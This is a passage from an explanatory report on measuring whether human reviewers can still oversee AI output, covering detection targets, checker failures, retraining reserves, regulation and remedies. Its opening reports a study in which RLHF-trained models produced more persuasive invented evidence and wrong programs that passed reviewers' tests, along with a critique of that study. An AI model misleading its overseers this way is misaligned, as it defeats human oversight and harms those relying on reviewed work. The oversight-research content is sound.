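The same people judged both versions, so a loss of skill can't explain the difference. Lower effort can't explain it either, at least as far as the researchers could measure effort. The freelancers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). People's explanations of their judgements suggest why they were fooled. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, but after training its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

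*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with how the original researchers had trained the model on text questions. The training software cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that assigned the rewards did not receive the text at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the answer was right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot ratings, with a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50.

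In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs. The critics think this may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read, but they didn't repeat that experiment or the tests with people.

Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It does less to weaken the finding that the same people can catch far fewer errors from one version of a model than from another, which is what matters for measuring reviewers. Here, the proportion of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, about as much as the whole decline in the payment example. A study of deskilling that changed the errors between tests could therefore mistake a difference between models for a large loss of skill.

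More recent studies confirm that people have trouble with AI errors but don't establish a trend. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can mask a factual error. If newer models write longer and better-referenced answers, people who use these cues will miss more errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a result in which medical trainees detected invented AI content with 55 percent accuracy, and 44.2 percent in complex cases. One measurement can't show whether trainees would have done better with an older model. Shi and colleagues write that people have to evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every generation of models, but they also measured performance only once.

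Their data do give a reason to expect errors to become harder to spot. People working alone did much worse on the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong than on the ones it got right, so people and models tend to fail on the same items. If a better model makes fewer mistakes mainly because it now gets easier items right, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated on the items that reviewers are worst at. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the overlap may be different in ordinary work.

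Other evidence suggests that as models improve, mistakes on easy questions aren't the first to disappear. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The 2026 exam of questions that most people find easy, described earlier, shows that current models still get some of them wrong, especially when they have to read an image. A reviewer may catch such a mistake immediately, but only if she looks at the image too. Mistakes on easy questions also aren't always easy to spot, since the participants in the 2024 study accepted many wrong answers to such questions.

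How hard an error is to spot depends as much on the task as on the age of the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people without assistance correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot. If a company moves its agent to a different kind of work, its reviewers' hit rate could therefore change sharply, even with the same model and no loss of skill.

A researcher could measure in a single day whether AI errors have become harder to spot, because old AI output doesn't change. She would collect answers to the same tasks from models released in successive years, have experts identify the errors, and show the answers to one group of reviewers in random order without naming the models. Zhou and colleagues have published their models' responses, which could supply the older errors. If she included only tasks that every model got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did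 with their two versions, she would learn whether newer models' errors on the same tasks are harder to spot. A random sample of each model's errors would also show the effect of newer models no longer failing on some tasks. The payment company needs the random sample, because its reviewers have to catch whatever mistakes the agent still makes.

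## Deciding whether reviewers can still oversee the system

Suppose the payment company shows that a year with the agent lowered its reviewers' d′ from 1.81 to 1.48. It still doesn't know whether they are good enough to approve the agent's changes. Reviewers can get worse and remain adequate, or stay the same at a level that was never adequate. The company needs a target to compare their scores with.

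### Choosing a target

A target sets both the share of errors that reviewers must catch and the share of sound work they may wrongly reject. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes a month, and 30 of them contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, three get through. If they also object to 5 percent of the sound changes, engineers must recheck about 49 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, they must recheck 194. Which combination is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does and how much of the engineers' time the extra work takes.

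The target determines how well reviewers must be able to tell flawed work from sound work:

required d′ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(detection rate)

For 90 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms, this is z(95%) + z(90%), or 1.645 + 1.282, which comes to 2.926 using unrounded values.

The payment reviewers fall far short of the target. They caught 70 percent of errors at the baseline and 58 percent of the same errors a year later, with false alarms on 10 percent of clean cases both times. If they had been more reluctant to object, so that their false-alarm rate fell to 5 percent, they would have caught only about 56 percent at the baseline and 44 percent a year later. Restoring their lost skill would therefore not be enough to meet the target. If the target were instead 50 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms, the required d′ would be 1.645, which they would have met at the baseline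 and missed after a year with the agent.

The target must also specify what help reviewers will have. Gan and Gan calculate the trained skill that people need when the usual checker is unavailable:

required skill = required d′² − d′² of untrained people − d′² of any checker that still works

In their illustration, untrained people have a d′² of 0.25. If no checker works, reaching the 90 percent target requires another 8.31 (8.56 − 0.25). The simulated organisation with the middle checker has 2.46, less than a third of that.

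A reviewer who scores a d′ of exactly 2.926 hasn't shown that she meets the target, because luck affects her score. On a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, she would have to catch about 97 errors with no more than five false alarms before the company could be 95 percent confident that her true d′ is at least 2.926.

### A minimum for when the checker fails

Suppose the reviewers and the automated checker together catch 99 percent of errors, and the reviewers alone catch 40 percent. If the checker is down on 5 percent of days, the company catches 96 percent of errors on average, well above a target of 90 percent. But on the days without the checker, 60 percent of errors get through.

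The average also depends on when errors occur. Gan and Gan point out that a single change to a system can both disable the checker and introduce errors. If errors are five times as common on days without the checker, the company's average falls to 87 percent, even though nobody's ability has changed. A minimum that applies whenever the checker fails avoids this problem. The company can also set it without estimating how often the checker will fail, which is hard to do from a short history of rare failures.

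Such a minimum can cost more than an organisation would otherwise choose to spend. In the simulation, organisations with better checkers maintain less skill. Requiring them to catch at least half of all errors during any checker failure therefore costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, but with the strongest it adds about 15 percent to the combined cost of errors and maintaining skill. An organisation that bears only part of the harm, such as a payment company that passes the cost of double charges on to its customers, has even less reason to maintain skill. If the simulated organisation with the middle checker bore 30 percent of the harm, it would detect 23 percent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 percent.

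The length of each failure matters as well as their total duration. Ten one-day failures and one ten-day failure give the same average availability, but a week of emergency training could help only during the ten-day failure.

### Why retraining comes too late

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails. Until the training takes effect, though, they have to work with the skill they already have. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. The company must therefore get through the period in which the checker fails and the next three. If it needs a skill level of 1 throughout, it must start with more:

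starting level = required level / (share of skill that survives each period)³ = 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The table applies this to the target of 90 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms, so a skill level of 1 stands for the required 8.31.

| Period | Skill, starting at 1 | Errors caught | Skill, starting at 1.372 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker fails | 1.000 | 90% | 1.372 | 96% |
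| One period later | 0.900 | 87% | 1.235 | 94% |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 84% | 1.111 | 92% |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 81% | 1.000 | 90% |

A team that barely meets the target when the checker fails therefore falls below it in the next period. To stay at 90 percent throughout, reviewers must be able to catch 96 percent of errors on the first day.

This may be too pessimistic, because reviewers who check everything by hand during a failure are also practising. Gan and Gan note that the company needs a smaller reserve if this practice maintains skill, if people already in training finish in time, or if the failure ends early. The size of the reserve also depends heavily on the estimated rate of loss. If 85 percent of skill survives each period, the company needs a starting level of 1.63. If it instead used the uncorrected estimate of 52 percent from the earlier example, where luck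 in the scores made the estimate lower than the true 85 percent, it would conclude that it needed 7.1.

### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some US regulators already require people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan summarise the federal rules for nuclear reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the job every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days (14 CFR 121.439).

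The pilot rule counts practice but doesn't measure how well the pilot performs. The reactor rules also require a test, which matters because someone can work many hours without encountering a fault. A code reviewer could spend 60 hours a quarter checking nearly perfect changes and never see a serious error. Like planted errors, the simulated events in reactor training let people practise for problems that seldom occur at work.

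Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI output, but basing the minimum amount of practice on the detection target instead of a number of hours. The payment company could have each reviewer check some changes every month without the automated checker and take an unaided test every year. If a reviewer fell below the target, a colleague would have to confirm her approvals until she passed again. A short test would reliably identify only people far below the target, so the company would also need to look at the whole team's results.

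### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as many AI systems in medical devices. The payment company's coding agent would probably not be classified as high-risk. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

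The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions could create certain risks.

Neither article sets a detection rate, a minimum amount of practice or a schedule for retesting overseers. A hospital could train its doctors when it introduced an AI system and never find out whether they still caught its errors three years later. Awareness of automation bias does not replace testing, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues note that the legal requirements for oversight are difficult to turn into testable criteria.

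Article 26 requires organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is also too short for studying deskilling. If the logs show how often people override the system, an organisation that deletes them after six months can't compare this year's overrides with last year's.

Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also weakened a separate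 duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

Guidelines and technical standards could still make the requirements for overseers more specific. The amendment adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others. One of those still in development covers human oversight. Its draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is mainly for organisations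 that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would be useful to add a requirement to test the people who do the checking, using planted errors and without their usual automated help.

### What a good score doesn't establish

A reviewer can pass every test and still be unable to prevent harm in real work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight, which the table applies to the payment reviewer.

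| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How she could pass the test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her objection can stop the change | At work, the software releases changes after an hour even if she has objected |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it | The test includes the bank's current manual, but at work she has an old one |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her decision | The test takes place in the morning, but she does most reviews at the end of a long shift |
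| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent the harm | Her bonus depends on how many changes she approves |

A detection test mainly measures part of the second condition. In Sterz and colleagues' account, competence makes a person more likely to meet the conditions but does not guarantee that she will.

Even that part covers only the kinds of error the researcher planted, so the company should also have experts look for other kinds in a random sample of the changes that reviewers approved.

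Reviewers may also have authority on paper that they can't use in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's decisions. Even a sensible rule, such as requiring a written report for every override, can discourage people from acting. They may let a doubtful output pass because they can't explain their doubt well enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that when people have responsibility without the means to intervene, oversight gives an illusion of control and overseers can become scapegoats for other people's failures.

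Objections also take up the time of whoever has to resolve them. Gan and Gan give the example of peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose 59.8 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose only 31.9 percent, so the number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. If the payment company hires more reviewers but only one engineer can block a release, the reviewers' objections may wait until it is too late to stop the release.

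Workload can also make a good test score misleading. Suppose the agent submits 200 changes a day, and the team can carefully check 40 without the automated checker. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in those 40 and the other 160 go unchecked, the company catches only 18 percent of all errors. If reviewers rush through all 200, a test that allowed fifteen minutes for each change can't predict how many errors they will catch. Gaube and colleagues also note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

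The company can test these conditions with a drill. On a busy day, it switches off the checker in a copy of its release system, adds some flawed changes to the usual number of sound ones, and records how long each takes to reach a reviewer. It also records how long the system takes to stop a change after someone objects. A correct objection that arrives after the release counts as a detection but not as a successful intervention. The drill should last long enough for a backlog to build up, since a team may cope for an hour but not for a week.

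### Testing a remedy

If scores fall, the company can try several remedies, but some improve results without improving anyone's skill. It should randomly assign reviewers to a remedy or a comparison group, then test both groups on new errors, with and without the automated checker.

| Remedy | What the comparison group does | What could be mistaken for restored skill |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on planted errors | Spends the same hours on ordinary reviews | Reviewers recognise only the kinds of error they practised |
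| Feedback on errors they approved | Gets no feedback until the study ends | Reviewers object more often to everything |
| One week in six without AI | Keeps using AI | Reviewers try harder because the arrangement is new |
| An interface that hides the checker's verdict until the reviewer gives her own | Sees the verdict from the start | Reviewers defer less but are no better at finding errors alone |

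Some evidence supports these remedies. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors in training became better at identifying them later. They also report that making people think through a case themselves before deciding seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, although people like such systems less. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 pooled analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. They add that exercises may not cover the full range of cases people see in routine work, so equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning. The tests should therefore include kinds of error that the practice left out.

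Testing reviewers without the checker shows whether their own skill has improved. Suppose two similar teams each catch 60 percent of errors with the checker and 45 percent without it. One team gets a new interface and now catches 70 percent with the checker but still 45 percent without it. The other practises for two months and now catches 66 percent with the checker and 55 percent without it. If false alarms haven't changed, the new interface helps more while the checker works, but only the practice has made reviewers better at catching errors when it fails. The company should test the second team again a few months after the practice ends to find out how long the gain lasts.

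The 2026 follow-up trial by Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy that improves aided checking. Among its 72 physicians, those who saw warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, which is useful for hospitals that can show such warnings. But the higher-scoring physicians had the warnings to help them, so the result doesn't show that they had regained a skill. Showing that would require earlier scores and a later test without warnings.

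Warnings can also make people distrust even sound advice, so a trial should report how often people reject it. A warning that appears only beside doubtful advice works like another automated checker, so the researcher should measure how often it is wrong.

### Alternatives to preserving human skill

An organisation may have better ways to prepare for a checker's failure than maintaining everyone's skill. Gan and Gan point out that it may need little or no reserve of human skill if a second checker still works, if decisions can safely wait, or if outside experts can arrive in time. They conclude that their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work.

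A good second checker can greatly reduce the skill that people need. If its d′ is 2.5, the trained skill required for 90 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms falls from 8.31 to 2.06. The simulated organisation with the middle checker already has more skill than that. But this calculation assumes that the second checker's evidence doesn't overlap with the reviewers' and that it keeps working when the first checker fails. Two checkers that run on the same cloud service may stop together, and two built on the same model may miss the same errors.

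Tolerating more false alarms also helps. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, reviewers need a trained skill of only 4.26 to catch 90 percent of errors. The payment company could go further and hold back every change until the checker returns. No new errors would reach customers, and reviewers would not need to work unaided. But a backlog would grow, and the delay might be acceptable for a new discount feature but not for an urgent security fix. A hospital often can't delay a diagnosis either.

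These alternatives work only if the company can tell when the checker fails. A checker may keep producing reports after the work has changed in ways it can't handle. Gan and Gan therefore recommend regularly testing it on new cases taken from current work. Somebody has to decide which of those cases contain errors, and a second AI model that misses the same errors can't do this reliably. The company might not need every reviewer to stay skilled, but it would still need a few people who regularly check work without AI and whose skill it keeps testing.
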